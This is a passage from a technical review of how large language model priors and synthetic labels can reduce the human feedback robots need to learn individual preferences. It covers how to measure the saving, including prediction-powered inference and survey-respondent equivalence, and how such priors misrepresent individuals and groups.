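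### When the LLM corrects the person

*Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Nazir and Banerjee, 2025) proposes combining human and LLM feedback to train a simulated car on a motorway. The paper presents this as a way to make up for the weaknesses of both, but it describes the LLM correcting the human feedback, not the reverse. The LLM looks for bias in the human feedback, and the software adjusts the feedback before the car learns from it.

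Three sets of rules simulated the human feedback, representing a balanced driver, an aggressive driver and a cautious driver who put safety first. The car's average reward was 28.5 with direct feedback from the balanced driver but fell to 7.0 with feedback from the cautious one. Nazir and Banerjee report that the methods using an LLM kept the reward at about the balanced driver's level.

The LLM's correction helps if there is one right way to drive and the person has judged it badly. But someone who gives cautious feedback may want a cautious car, and correcting their caution as a bias would then remove information the robot needs to learn their preferences. The reward of 7.0 measures how well the car met the simulator's goals, not whether a nervous passenger would have been happier in it.

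With Bayes' rule, enough consistent answers would outweigh the prior. A filter prevents this if it rewrites unusual feedback before the robot receives it. Even if the passenger repeatedly asks for more distance from the lorry ahead, the robot receives a request for a normal distance each time.

The reverse arrangement would be safer for personal preferences. The LLM could flag answers that seem odd, and the robot could ask the person whether they meant them. This would take more of the person's time, but only for the unusual answers, which reveal the most about how this person differs from others.

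### A reward model shared by many robots

Another way to reduce the input needed from each new user is to train one reward model in advance and reuse it. Robometer, from March 2026, is one such model, trained on many robot trajectories. With PLARE, Gemini has to label new comparisons for every task, whereas a general reward model can score a new robot's attempts directly. The people who supplied or labelled the original recordings do that work only once.

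Training on robot data should help most where LLMs trained mainly on text and photographs are weak, such as judging whether a gripper is holding a cup. It helps less with predicting which of two successful movements a particular owner would prefer. If the recordings show cups arriving safely by many routes, a model can learn that all the routes succeed. It can't learn that a new owner minds coffee passing over the laptop unless the data also includes how people with different preferences judged the same movements. CAPE, the method that predicts a new user's preferences from those of earlier users, depended on such data.

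An LLM has the advantage that the owner can describe such a preference in the prompt, and the LLM will apply it to the next labels. A shared reward model could therefore judge whether the cup has arrived, while an LLM judges how it got there. It would still be unclear what happens when the owner's wishes are not in the prompt.

### Whose preference a synthetic label describes

Suppose 80% of people want the robot to carry coffee around the laptop, and the other 20% want it to take the shortest path. An LLM that has only the task description will probably label the detour as better every time, so its labels will match what 80% of people want.

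Here the labels are right every time for four people out of five and wrong every time for the fifth, so more labels from the same prompt would not help the fifth person. If each person instead disagreed with a random fifth of the labels, the errors would be harmless, because a majority of five independent labels would be right 94% of the time and more labels would raise this further. Researchers can use a small sample of human labels to correct the average error of synthetic ones, but this would not identify the fifth person.

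Two answers from a person can reverse a robot's initial estimate of what that person wants. If the robot starts with a probability of 20% that its owner wants the shortest path, and the owner answers correctly 90% of the time, one answer in favour of that path raises the probability to 69%, and a second raises it to 95%.

This works only if the robot treats the LLM's labels as a prior. Synthetic labels have the same form as a person's comparisons, so it is easy to train on both as one dataset. Suppose the dataset contains 20 synthetic labels in favour of the detour, and the robot counts each as a separate answer from its owner. The owner would then have to choose the shortest path 20 times just to bring the robot back to its original 20%, and twice more to reach 95%.

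## How to measure the human input saved

Counting a synthetic label as one answer from the owner assumes that it can replace one real answer. A better measure would estimate how many real answers the LLM's contribution can replace. Robotics researchers mostly estimate this by comparing how fast a robot learns with and without the LLM. Statisticians have worked on the same problem for surveys and reached more cautious conclusions.

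### Reading a saving off two learning curves

A learning curve plots performance against the amount of human input. To find the saving, choose a level of performance $q$ and compare how much input each method needs to reach it:

$$S(q) = 1 - \frac{n_1(q)}{n_0(q)}$$

Here $n_0(q)$ is the smallest amount of human input the baseline needs to reach $q$, and $n_1(q)$ is the amount the method with the LLM needs. A saving of 75% is the same as "4 times less data", because then $n_0/n_1 = 4$.

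The result depends heavily on $q$. In this invented case, each entry is the share of pairs of movements that the learned reward ranks correctly:

| Demonstrations | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55% | 61% | 68% | 76% | 80% |
| With an LLM | 68% | 72% | 76% | 79% | 80% |

To be right 68% of the time, the robot needs 5 demonstrations with the LLM instead of 20. The LLM halves the number needed to reach 76%, but doesn't reduce the number needed to reach 80%. A paper could truthfully report "up to 4 times less data" from these curves, but someone who needs a robot that is right 80% of the time would still have to give 80 demonstrations.

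Small errors also matter more where a curve is flat. Between 40 and 80 demonstrations, the baseline gains only one percentage point per ten demonstrations, so a one-point error in measured performance shifts the estimate of $n_0$ by about ten demonstrations.

The baseline can matter as much as the level. Hwang and colleagues report a 4.7-fold saving for Masked IRL, but the saving is at most 1.33-fold against a baseline that also uses masks.

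If the baseline never reaches the chosen level, the ratio can't be calculated. This happened on most tasks in *ICPL*, where an LLM writes reward functions and a person picks among the resulting robots. The reported 30-fold reduction roughly matches 1,500 comparisons divided by ICPL's 49, but the baselines were still behind after 15,000. On the two easiest tasks, the baselines matched ICPL's score with 49 comparisons, while ICPL needed 5, so the saving was at most tenfold.

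A study also needs a baseline in which the LLM works without a person. For ICPL's four-legged runner, GPT-4's drafts without feedback did about as well as the best method that learned from scratch, so only the improvement beyond that level can be due to the person's choices.

Finally, the saving depends on the unit of measurement. In the study by M R and colleagues, training the model to ask better questions reduced the number of questions by 43% but the time taken by only 18%. Time is usually the best unit if the aim is to spare people effort, and workload questionnaires can also measure how tiring that time was.

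### The main results side by side

| Study | Input counted | Who supplied it | Baseline | LLM | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues (Masked IRL) | Demonstrations | A program | Same network without masks | GPT-4o | 4.7 times fewer |
| *ICPL* | Comparisons | A program | Three methods that learn from scratch | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Over 30 times fewer |
| Holk and colleagues (PREDILECT) | Comparisons | A program, which also gave reasons | Comparisons without reasons | None in this test | 200 instead of 400 |
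| Abi Nader and colleagues (QuickLAP) | Corrections | A program | Steering without remarks | GPT-4o | Lower error after one than after four |
| LGA | Demonstrations | A program | Imitation from the full image | GPT-4 (June 2023) | No ratio; more successes with 10 to 50 |
| Peng and colleagues (PLGA) | Demonstrations | A program | LGA and ordinary imitation | GPT-4 | No ratio; more successes with 20 |
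| Clark and colleagues (LGPL) | Ranked gaits | A program | Ranking random gaits | GPT-4 | No ratio; 51% less error |
| Li and colleagues (GATE) | Minutes | Real people | Writing a paragraph | GPT-4 (June 2023) | No ratio; better predictions in 6 of 10 settings |
| M R and colleagues | Questions | Real people | Same model before training | Qwen3-8B | 43% fewer |
| Hyk and Saisubramanian (CLIPR) | LLM calls | A simulated user | Learning from continual corrections | Four LLMs from 2025 | Up to 96% fewer |

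The largest reductions in human input all come from tests in which a program took the person's place. A program doesn't tire or change its answers, and it can answer 15,000 questions, so researchers can measure long learning curves. With real people, researchers usually fix the amount of input and compare the results. This can show that a method is better, but not how much input it saves.

The table mixes different quantities, so its last column is not a ranking. For example, QuickLAP's single correction came with a remark, which the count of corrections does not include.

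### Work that the counts leave out

Writing the prompts takes human work. Masked IRL's prompt for clarifying vague instructions explains the layout of a table with 19 numbers for each of 21 moments. It recommends measuring horizontal distance to bulky objects, such as a person, and forbids mentioning the same object in two instructions. Researchers who knew which features they were testing made these decisions about what the demonstrations could mean. Each demonstration also came with an instruction, which a real user would have to say or type.

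The robot also needs a description of the scene. Masked IRL received the exact positions of the laptop and the person. In PLGA's simulations, the captioning software worked from a perfect outline of every object, and the researchers gave GPT-4 a list of up to 48 objects and 17 colours or textures to choose from. CLIPR needs 10 or 11 example requests that together cover every preference that will matter later, so someone has to anticipate those preferences.

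Running a method several times and choosing the best result also takes human input, which is easy to miss when researchers can choose by the true task score. ICPL's main scores are the best of five complete runs, chosen this way. One run takes 49 comparisons, so a person who wanted the same chance of a good result would need 245, plus a few more to choose among the five winners. The competing methods were scored the same way, so the ratio between the methods may still be fair, but 49 underestimates the human work.

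Set-up work matters less if many people benefit from it. With $F$ for the set-up time, $m$ for the number of owners who share it, $n$ for the number of answers each owner gives and $t$ for the time per answer, the total human time per owner is

$$T = \frac{F}{m} + t\,n$$

If an engineer spends ten hours on prompts and lists, and this saves each owner 20 minutes, the method breaks even at 30 owners. A product can easily reach that many, but a laboratory that writes new prompts for each task and tests them on a dozen people may spend more human time than it saves.

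### The same methods with newer models

Most of the savings in the table come from experiments with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have long overtaken. In 2026, Hyk and Saisubramanian reran GATE's interviews and TidyBot's rule-writing with Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano. With no information about the user, these models chose the user's preferred option in an average of 50.3% of kitchen requests, 28.0% of decisions about where to put objects, and 30.8% of requests to fetch something. GATE's interview raised all three figures and nearly doubled the last.

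So better models did not make the questions unnecessary. The test almost guaranteed this, because the researchers had invented one preference profile for each benchmark. A model can't use common knowledge to predict invented details such as a strict order of Coke, Pepsi and Sprite. GATE also did worse with five turns of conversation than with fifteen, so questions after the fifth still gave the newer models useful information.

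These results are for a fixed number of questions, so they don't show how much human input was saved. To update the 4.7-fold or 30-fold figure, someone would have to redraw both learning curves with a current model. A stronger model would probably raise ICPL's advantage over learning from scratch, because its first drafts would be better, but it would also leave less for the person's choices to improve.

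### What a prior worth ten answers adds

The value of a prior is easier to calculate in a small example. Suppose an owner wants the coffee to take the long way round the laptop on some days and the direct route on others. The robot needs to know how often the owner prefers the long way, which is option A. The LLM's prior counts as ten answers, eight of them for A. The robot then asks on ten random days and gets $x$ answers for A, so its estimate is

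$$\hat p = \frac{8 + x}{20}$$

Mean squared error is the average of $(\hat p - p)^2$ over all the sets of ten answers the owner might give, where $p$ is the true frequency. It has two parts:

$$\text{MSE} = \left(\frac{8+10p}{20} - p\right)^2 + \frac{10\,p(1-p)}{20^2}$$

The first part is the squared bias, which arises because the prior pulls the estimate towards 0.8. The second is the variance, which comes from the chance involved in asking on only ten days. Without a prior, the share of A among $n$ real answers has no bias and a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. Setting the two errors equal gives the number of real answers that would be just as accurate:

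$$n_{\text{eq}} = \frac{p(1-p)}{\text{MSE}}$$

If the true frequency is 0.75, the squared bias is $0.025^2 = 0.0006$ and the variance is $0.0047$, which add up to an error of $0.0053$. Dividing $0.75 \times 0.25$ by this gives 35.

| True frequency of A | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error | Equivalent real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 0.0006 | 0.0047 | 0.0053 | 35 |
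| 0.60 | 0.0100 | 0.0060 | 0.0160 | 15 |
| 0.50 | 0.0225 | 0.0063 | 0.0288 | 9 |
| 0.30 | 0.0625 | 0.0053 | 0.0678 | 3 |

Ten real answers and a prior worth ten can be as accurate as 40 real answers, because real answers vary by chance while the prior contributes exactly eight out of ten every time. If the prior is right, adding it halves the typical error, which would otherwise take four times as many answers.

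At a true frequency of 0.5, the ten real answers and the prior together are worth only about nine real answers, so the robot would do better to ignore the LLM. The prior helps only if the true frequency is between about 0.53 and 0.93. This range is fairly wide, so an imperfect prior can still be useful.

The ratio shrinks as real answers accumulate. With 100 real answers and a true frequency of 0.75, the estimate is as accurate as one from 119 real answers alone, so the ratio falls from 3.5 to 1.2. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports the same pattern in real surveys, where the gain from adding LLM answers shrank in all three datasets as the number of human participants grew from 50 to 200.

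### Correcting many synthetic labels with a few human ones

In the example, the robot had to decide in advance how much to trust the LLM. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, described a way to measure the LLM's error instead. The method uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of predicted ones, and works with any predictor, however poor. For averages, it is a form of what survey statisticians have long called the difference estimator:

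$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_i) - Y_i\bigr)$$

The first sum is the average of the LLM's labels $f(\tilde X_i)$ on $N$ cases that no person has labelled. The second is the LLM's average error on $n$ cases that also have a human label $Y_i$.

For example, suppose a robot maker wants to estimate the share of household scenes in which people want the cup to go around an object. An LLM labels 10,000 scenes and answers "around" for 80% of them. People and the LLM both label another 100 scenes, drawn at random from the same collection. People answer "around" for 68 of these and the LLM for 82, so the LLM's figure is 14 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate is 80% minus 14 points, or 66%.

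How much human input does this save? The approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the LLM's errors and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of its labels. Suppose the LLM and the people disagreed on 18 of the 100 scenes, with the LLM answering "around" in 16 of these. The margin of error is then 7.9 points, compared with 9.1 for the human labels alone. It would take 134 human labels to reach 7.9 points without the LLM, so 10,000 synthetic labels have saved 34 human ones.

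If the predictor is bad enough, its errors vary more than the human labels do, and the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the predictions a weight $\lambda$, chosen from the data. With $\lambda = 0$ the estimate uses only the human labels, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the same as in the original method. In the example, the best weight is about 0.69, and with it the 100 human labels give an estimate as precise as about 148 would alone.

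Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, turned this into a simple rule for comparing two systems on the same inputs. If synthetic scores are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is approximately

$$\text{saving} \approx \rho^2$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation, across inputs, between the difference in the scores people give two systems and the difference in the scores the automatic scorer gives them. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the human labels, 0.7 saves about half, and 0.9 saves 81%. Cutting the labels 30-fold would need a correlation of 0.98. Gao and colleagues tested the approach on six sets of machine translations, but the same formula would apply to two robot policies tried in the same scenes.

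Synthetic labels are worth much less under this rule than in the earlier calculation for PLARE, which assumed that Gemini's mistakes were independent. Prediction-powered inference doesn't assume this. If an LLM matches people's yes-or-no labels 72.5% of the time, which was Gemini's average accuracy in PLARE, and errs equally in both directions, the correlation is 0.45. The LLM then saves about 20% of the human labels needed to estimate an average, however many labels it produces, because human labels are still needed to measure its errors.

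*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) also gives formulas for calculating beforehand how many human labels a study needs. They reduce to the standard formulas if the predictions contain no information. Planning a study as if predictions were human labels makes it too small.

### How many respondents an LLM is worth

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, studied surveys in which an LLM plays all the respondents. They gave the LLM profiles with details such as education and religion, then asked it survey questions. More simulated answers make the confidence interval narrower, but it narrows around the LLM's average instead of real people's. In their illustration, 40% of real people would say yes and the LLM's average is 60%. With six or fewer simulated answers the interval is too wide to be useful, and with about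 18 or more it no longer includes the true 40%.

They therefore look for the largest number of simulated answers that is still safe, using earlier questions that real people have answered:

$$\hat k = \max\bigl\{k : G(i) \le \alpha/2 \;\text{ for every } i \le k\bigr\}$$

$G(i)$ is the share of those questions on which the interval from $i$ simulated answers misses the average of the real answers, and $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of misses, such as 5%. The threshold is half of $\alpha$ because the average of the real answers is only an estimate of the true value, so an interval can miss the true value but still contain that average. The method also widens the intervals by a constant factor $C$, and $\hat k / C$ is the number of real respondents the LLM is worth.

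In the June 2026 version of the paper, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people on questions about American public opinion, the most of the eight models tested. On school mathematics questions, where the models had to answer as pupils would, all eight were worth around 20 pupils or fewer. For an evenly split yes-or-no question, the standard error is 6.6 percentage points with a random sample of 58 people and 11.2 with a sample of 20.

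Finding this out took far more than 58 people. Huang and colleagues chose $\hat k$ using three fifths of the opinion dataset's 385 questions, each with at least 400 real answers, so they used at least 92,400 answers. Using this much data makes sense for a polling company that already has the old surveys and wants to ask many similar questions, but no such archive exists for a new kind of household robot.

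*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) defines an LLM's worth differently, as the amount of real data from the same domain that a supervised learning algorithm needs to predict as well as the LLM does. This is close to the saving defined from two learning curves. The level $q$ is the LLM's performance without human input, and the measure is the amount of data at which the baseline's curve reaches $q$. An LLM could score well on this measure and poorly on the other measure, which concerns the precision of an estimated average rather than predictions.

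### From a survey average to one owner

Survey methods could help set the weight of the prior, which the example arbitrarily put at ten answers. A test on similar questions with known answers could show whether two or fifty would be better. Survey methods could also show on which topics an LLM predicts people's answers accurately enough to be worth consulting.

However, the LLM's 58 respondents are members of the public, and their answers only partly predict what the robot's owner wants. Suppose a perfect survey finds that 80% of people want the cup to go around the laptop. Uncertainty about a particular owner's preference then falls from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, a gain of 0.28 bits. If both routes are equally likely beforehand, one answer from the owner that is right 90% of the time gains 0.53 bits, so asking the owner once about this preference is more informative than the survey.

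A more detailed profile of the owner may not help much. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* describes a group of women in a nutrition survey who were aged 66 to 70, had the same ethnic background, weighed 60 to 70 kg and followed no special diet. Their daily energy intake still ranged from 500 to 2,500 kcal. When an LLM predicted individual intake from demographic details, its average error was 1,257 kcal. Adding a persona increased the error to 1,418 kcal, and training the model on data from the same domain reduced it to 815 kcal.

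People also judge different things in a robot's task than in a survey. Someone can agree in a questionnaire that robots should keep coffee away from electronics and still object when the arm swings towards their face to do so. GPT-4o's value for predicting political opinions doesn't show how well it would predict that reaction. Researchers would need real people's judgements of many robot movements to measure this, and the result would apply only to similar movements.

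Even with those judgements, the statistics become harder when a robot changes its behaviour. Prediction-powered inference starts from a fixed collection of cases where only labels are missing. *PERRY* (2025), a paper on estimating how well a policy will perform, points out that in its setting the software has to generate both the trajectories and their returns (the total reward each one earns). The standard method doesn't cover this. A robot that has learned a new reward will also move in new ways, so the 100 scenes that people labelled last month may no longer be a random sample of what it does.

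## When the model's prior does not fit the person

An LLM's guess about a robot's owner can go wrong in four ways. It may be right about most people but wrong about an owner who is an exception. It may misrepresent the group the owner belongs to, or overestimate how rationally people choose. It may also be stated with more confidence than its accuracy justifies. These faults need different remedies, since a more accurate picture of the public does not help with an owner who disagrees with the public. Researchers have measured these faults mainly in surveys and laboratory choices, so it is largely unknown how often each one misleads a robot.

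### The typical person and this one

Some robotics researchers explicitly ask the model about the typical person. When Merker and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label the features of the coffee task, their prompt defined a feature as relevant only if "a typical human" would expect a clearly bad outcome when the robot ignored it. GPT-5.2 had to label doubtful features irrelevant. Most people don't mind coffee passing over an apple, so distance to the apple fails this test, and the robot will never ask about it, even if its owner doesn't want drips on the fruit. The experiment could not reveal this problem, because the simulated people had no preferences about the apple or the other three distractors.

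The closest test of whether an LLM can guess an individual's reasons comes from market research. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) codes the reasons people gave for their interest in a product, then uses the codes to predict how likely each person is to buy it. One respondent doubted that plant-based ingredients would protect well enough, so the product's natural image made it less appealing to them. An LLM that assumes shoppers like natural ingredients would wrongly predict that this image made the product more appealing to this person.

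People's own reasons gave the best predictions. Reasons simulated by an LLM often made the predictions worse. Similarly, in the robot experiments with PLGA, acting on GPT-4's best guess worked no better for personal preferences than having no reason at all.

### Groups that a model represents poorly

A robot could tell the LLM its owner's age or religion, but this helps only if the LLM knows what people of that age or religion want. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, tested nine LLMs on 1,498 questions from American opinion polls. They compared the probabilities an LLM gave to the possible answers with the shares of people who chose them, both for all respondents and for 60 demographic groups. The score is

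$$\mathcal{A}(D_1,D_2) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{\mathcal{WD}(D_1(q),D_2(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the two sets of shares, $Q$ is the set of questions and $N$ is the number of answers on offer. The answers to most questions form a scale, such as "a great deal" to "not at all". The Wasserstein distance, $\mathcal{WD}$, is the average number of steps respondents would have to move along that scale to turn one set of shares into the other. With four answers, a score of 0.7 means an average move of 0.9 steps.

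All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any of the LLMs was. Most of the LLMs matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. OpenAI's training on human feedback seems to have widened the gaps. Its davinci model, trained only on internet text, scored 0.774 with liberals and 0.772 with very conservative people. The scores fell to 0.721 and 0.661 for text-davinci-003, which was also trained on human feedback.

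All nine models matched people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers poorly. Santurkar and colleagues point out that almost none of the people who gave OpenAI feedback for an earlier model were over 65. This gap is worrying for assistive robots, since many of their users would be old.

The model text-davinci-003 also tended to put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, even on questions that divide people within the same party. On contentious topics, its answers matched the most common view among liberals and moderates, but not the spread of their views. Prompting the models to answer as a member of a given group improved the match only modestly. Santurkar and colleagues tried three wordings for each of 22 groups and kept the best for each question. In most cases, the match improved by a similar amount for every group, so the poorly matched groups were still matched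 less well than the others.

These models are long out of date. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses many of the same questions to test reward models, which score texts by how much people should like them. Scoring texts is closer to labelling a robot's behaviour. Most of the reward models matched a group's opinions better when the prompt did not mention the group, and they appeared to stereotype some groups. Adding the owner's age to a prompt could therefore make the prior worse.

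*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) compared four LLMs with 3,200 participants across 16 demographic identities. It found that LLMs can misportray groups and flatten them, making their members look more alike than they are.

Flattening does the most harm when it stops a robot from asking. Suppose 60% of owners over 70 want a robot to announce itself before it enters a room and 40% find this annoying, but an LLM estimates that 95% want it. A robot that starts from this estimate and acts once it is 95% sure will announce itself without asking, which annoys 40% of these owners. If it started from the true 60%, it would ask, and two consistent answers that are each right 90% of the time would make it more than 95% sure of either preference.

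None of these studies involved a robot. Their figures show that an LLM can be badly wrong about a group, but they don't measure how wrong it would be about kitchen tasks. An LLM that misjudges opinions on gun control may still correctly predict how people like their coffee carried.

### Expecting people to be too rational

Robots also need to know how people's choices follow from what they want. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested LLMs' grasp of this with 9,831 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. The researchers asked five LLMs to reason step by step about which gamble a person would choose. A simple standard of rationality is to take the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the average payout over many plays.

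| | Correlation with the highest expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.48 | – |

The strongest models predicted that people would nearly always maximise expected value, but real people do so much less consistently. When GPT-4o predicted monkeys' choices instead, the choices it predicted were less rational and closer to those humans made.

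Step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation with people's choices for all four models tested both with and without it, but increased the squared error for three of them. With reasoning, a model gave the same answer every time, whereas participants were often divided. Without reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo seemed to ignore the probabilities in some cases.

Robots more often do the reverse and infer a preference from a choice. Liu and colleagues had the LLMs compare 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, choosing that sweet over two others together is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for electric shocks. This is encouraging, but the experiment compared GPT-4o's inferences with people's, not with what the choosers wanted, and people also expect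 others to be more rational than they are.

The same assumption appears in robot prompts. In ALGAE's coffee task, Peng and colleagues told GPT-4o that the person's path was correct and the robot's was incorrect, then asked it for the feature that explained why. This wording does not account for movements the person made by accident.

A robot that overestimates people's rationality also becomes confident too quickly. Suppose it assumes that people answer correctly 99% of the time when the true figure is 90%. If it starts with even odds between two preferences, one answer makes it 99% confident in one of them, and it stops asking. One time in ten, that preference is the wrong one.

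The problem may persist in newer models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models maximise expected gains unless prompted to do otherwise. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that LLMs play economic games differently from people, and that these differences have persisted across model generations and prompts. LLMs share money more fairly than people do and cooperate more often. In games where players try to guess what others will guess, LLMs also choose closer to the answer that perfect reasoners would reach.

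*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), however, fitted a four-parameter model of risky choice to LLMs and people, and found that most of the LLMs had roughly human attitudes to risk and probability. All three of these newer works, though, tested what LLMs choose for themselves, not what they predict people will choose. The LLMs' choices and predictions gave similar results in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but those experiments used models from 2024.

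### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

One obvious remedy is to train an LLM on what people actually did. The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. It is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained further on psychology experiments (*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, 2026). According to Pirolli's *Not Even Wrong* (2025), the data contain over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, and Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised model for each task.

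Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) asked in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* whether the model could also stand in for a participant. When predicting, the model forecasts a person's next choice from their real choices so far, but to simulate a participant it has to produce the whole sequence with only its own earlier choices to go on.

In one test, one of two options paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 rounds. People switch to the better option within several rounds of the swap. A program that simply repeats the last choice predicts most of their choices correctly, because people rarely switch, but when it plays by itself it never switches. Centaur showed a milder form of this weakness. It was better than the original Llama at predicting choices, which came from a standard learning model instead of real participants. But when it played by itself,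 it adapted less clearly than Llama, and in some runs it stayed with the losing option.

In a second task, Centaur missed a well-known pattern in which people explore more when they have more rounds left, even though this task was in its training data. On a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, it was worse than a specialised model at both predicting and producing choices. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is more favourable and describes Centaur's simulated behaviour as often hard to tell from people's, but still recommends continual checks against human data that was not used to train the model.

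For robots, these criticisms matter most where an LLM simulates a person in an experiment. A robot that already has a record of its owner's choices only needs to predict the next one, which Centaur does well. On the first day with an owner, the robot has no record and has to rely on the model's prior about people in general. All of Centaur's tasks are laboratory tasks, so nobody yet knows whether its training would help predict how someone wants a cup carried.

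### Whether 70% means 70%

Confidence scores are well calibrated if, for example, claims rated at 70% are true 70% of the time. Methods that use an LLM's stated confidence depend on this calibration. PLGA asks the person only when the scores are spread out, so if the model is overconfident, PLGA skips questions whose answers would correct it. In QuickLAP, a confidence of 0.9 makes the robot accept almost all of GPT-4o's suggestion. ALGAE's prompts for the simulated tasks also asked GPT-4o for a confidence between 0 and 1, but Peng and colleagues do not report whether these scores were accurate.

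Researchers could check an LLM's stated confidence by collecting demonstrations from people who then state their true reasons, picking out the cases in which the LLM rated its guess at about 70%, and counting how often it was right. With 50 such cases, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes more than 320 cases. The result holds only for that model, prompt and kind of task.

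A well-calibrated prior could still fail to fit an individual. If 80% of owners want the detour, an LLM that gives every owner an 80% chance of wanting it is well calibrated, but it favours the wrong route for one owner in five. Calibration would only keep the probability of the other route high enough for those owners' answers to overturn the guess quickly.

### Testing a guess on new demonstrations

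ALGAE's check misses a wrong reason if it fits the demonstration. A wrong reason is likely to fit, because GPT-4o guessed it from that same demonstration. A stricter check holds out one demonstration and tests whether the guessed reason predicts it.

The demonstration has to come from a different layout, because another detour around the laptop in the same layout would fit both a wish to protect it and a wish to have the coffee close by. When the laptop is next to the person, as in the earlier example, one demonstration of the path that stays away from both the laptop and the person multiplies the odds in favour of protecting the laptop by about 7.

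A direct answer that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of the guess it supports by 9, and answering takes less effort than guiding an arm. With a demonstration, the person doesn't have to know or state the reason. But a failed test shows only that the robot's guess was wrong. Because the LLM will use the failed case to make a new guess, testing that guess fairly takes another new demonstration.

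### Showing the reason to the person

The robot can also state the rule it has inferred, such as "I'll keep drinks away from electronics". The person can check this in a few seconds and may notice that the rule is wrong or too broad. They might reply that only the laptop matters.

People may also accept a plausible reason that was not theirs, especially if they hadn't thought about it before. Holk and colleagues let people explain their choices in their own words to avoid influencing which features people considered. This takes more typing, but the market research suggests that the extra effort is worthwhile.

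### Giving the prior less weight

A robot can protect itself without asking anything extra by mixing the LLM's prior with an even one. In the earlier example with eight possible reasons for a detour, the mixed prior is

$$P_\varepsilon(h) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P(h) + \frac{\varepsilon}{8}$$

where $P(h)$ is the LLM's probability for reason $h$ and $\varepsilon$ is the share of the even prior. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a probability of 0.7 becomes 0.585, 0.01 becomes 0.033, and 0 becomes 0.025. As before, each "yes" multiplies the odds by 9, and the robot stops at 95%. The table shows how many answers it needs when the LLM gave the true reason a probability of 0.7, 0.01 or 0.

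| Share of even prior | LLM gave 0.7 | LLM gave 0.01 | LLM gave 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 4 | never |
| 3% | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 20% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 100% | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With 20% mixed in, the robot needs one more answer when the LLM was right and one fewer when the LLM gave the true reason only a 1% probability. If those were the only two cases, mixing would reduce the average number of answers only if the LLM were badly wrong more often than it was right. The stronger argument for mixing is the case in the last column, where the robot would otherwise never learn the true reason.

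A 3% share already provides that protection and adds no questions when the LLM is right. This is partly luck, because one answer takes the robot to 95.1%, just over the threshold. Still, a small share is enough to remove the zero probabilities, and a larger one makes sense only if the LLM is often badly wrong. Data on how often the LLM's guesses missed people's true reasons would help to set the share.

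Another way to weaken a prior is to raise every probability to a power between 0 and 1, then rescale them to sum to 1. With a power of 0.5, a split of 99% to 1% becomes about 91% to 9%. This suits an LLM that is consistently overconfident, but any option the LLM gave zero probability stays at zero.

Neither method helps when the person's reason is not on the list. For example, if someone took the detour because of a sore shoulder, the robot can only divide its probability among eight wrong explanations. It needs a ninth option, "something else", and should ask an open question when that option becomes likely.

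The robot can also look for signs that nothing on its list fits. Merker and colleagues cite a 2020 method, co-developed by Bobu, that estimates a person's rationality together with the weights. If the best estimate is that the person moves almost at random, the robot is probably missing the feature that explains the movement. The method predates the use of LLMs for such priors.

### Recovering from a misaligned reward

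*Robots That Know What to Ask*, by Merker and colleagues, presents Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), a way for a robot to correct a wrong reward it has already learned. The paper matches Bobu's description of one of her group's three papers at the 2026 conference Robotics: Science and Systems. The error ASQ corrects comes from demonstrations that neglected a feature, not from an LLM, but the method could work for either.

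ASQ measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. A wide spread suggests that the person neglected the feature or did not care about it. The robot scores every set $U$ of features that the person may have neglected:

$$P(U \mid \sigma^2) \propto P(U)\prod_i P(\sigma_i^2 \mid o_i)$$

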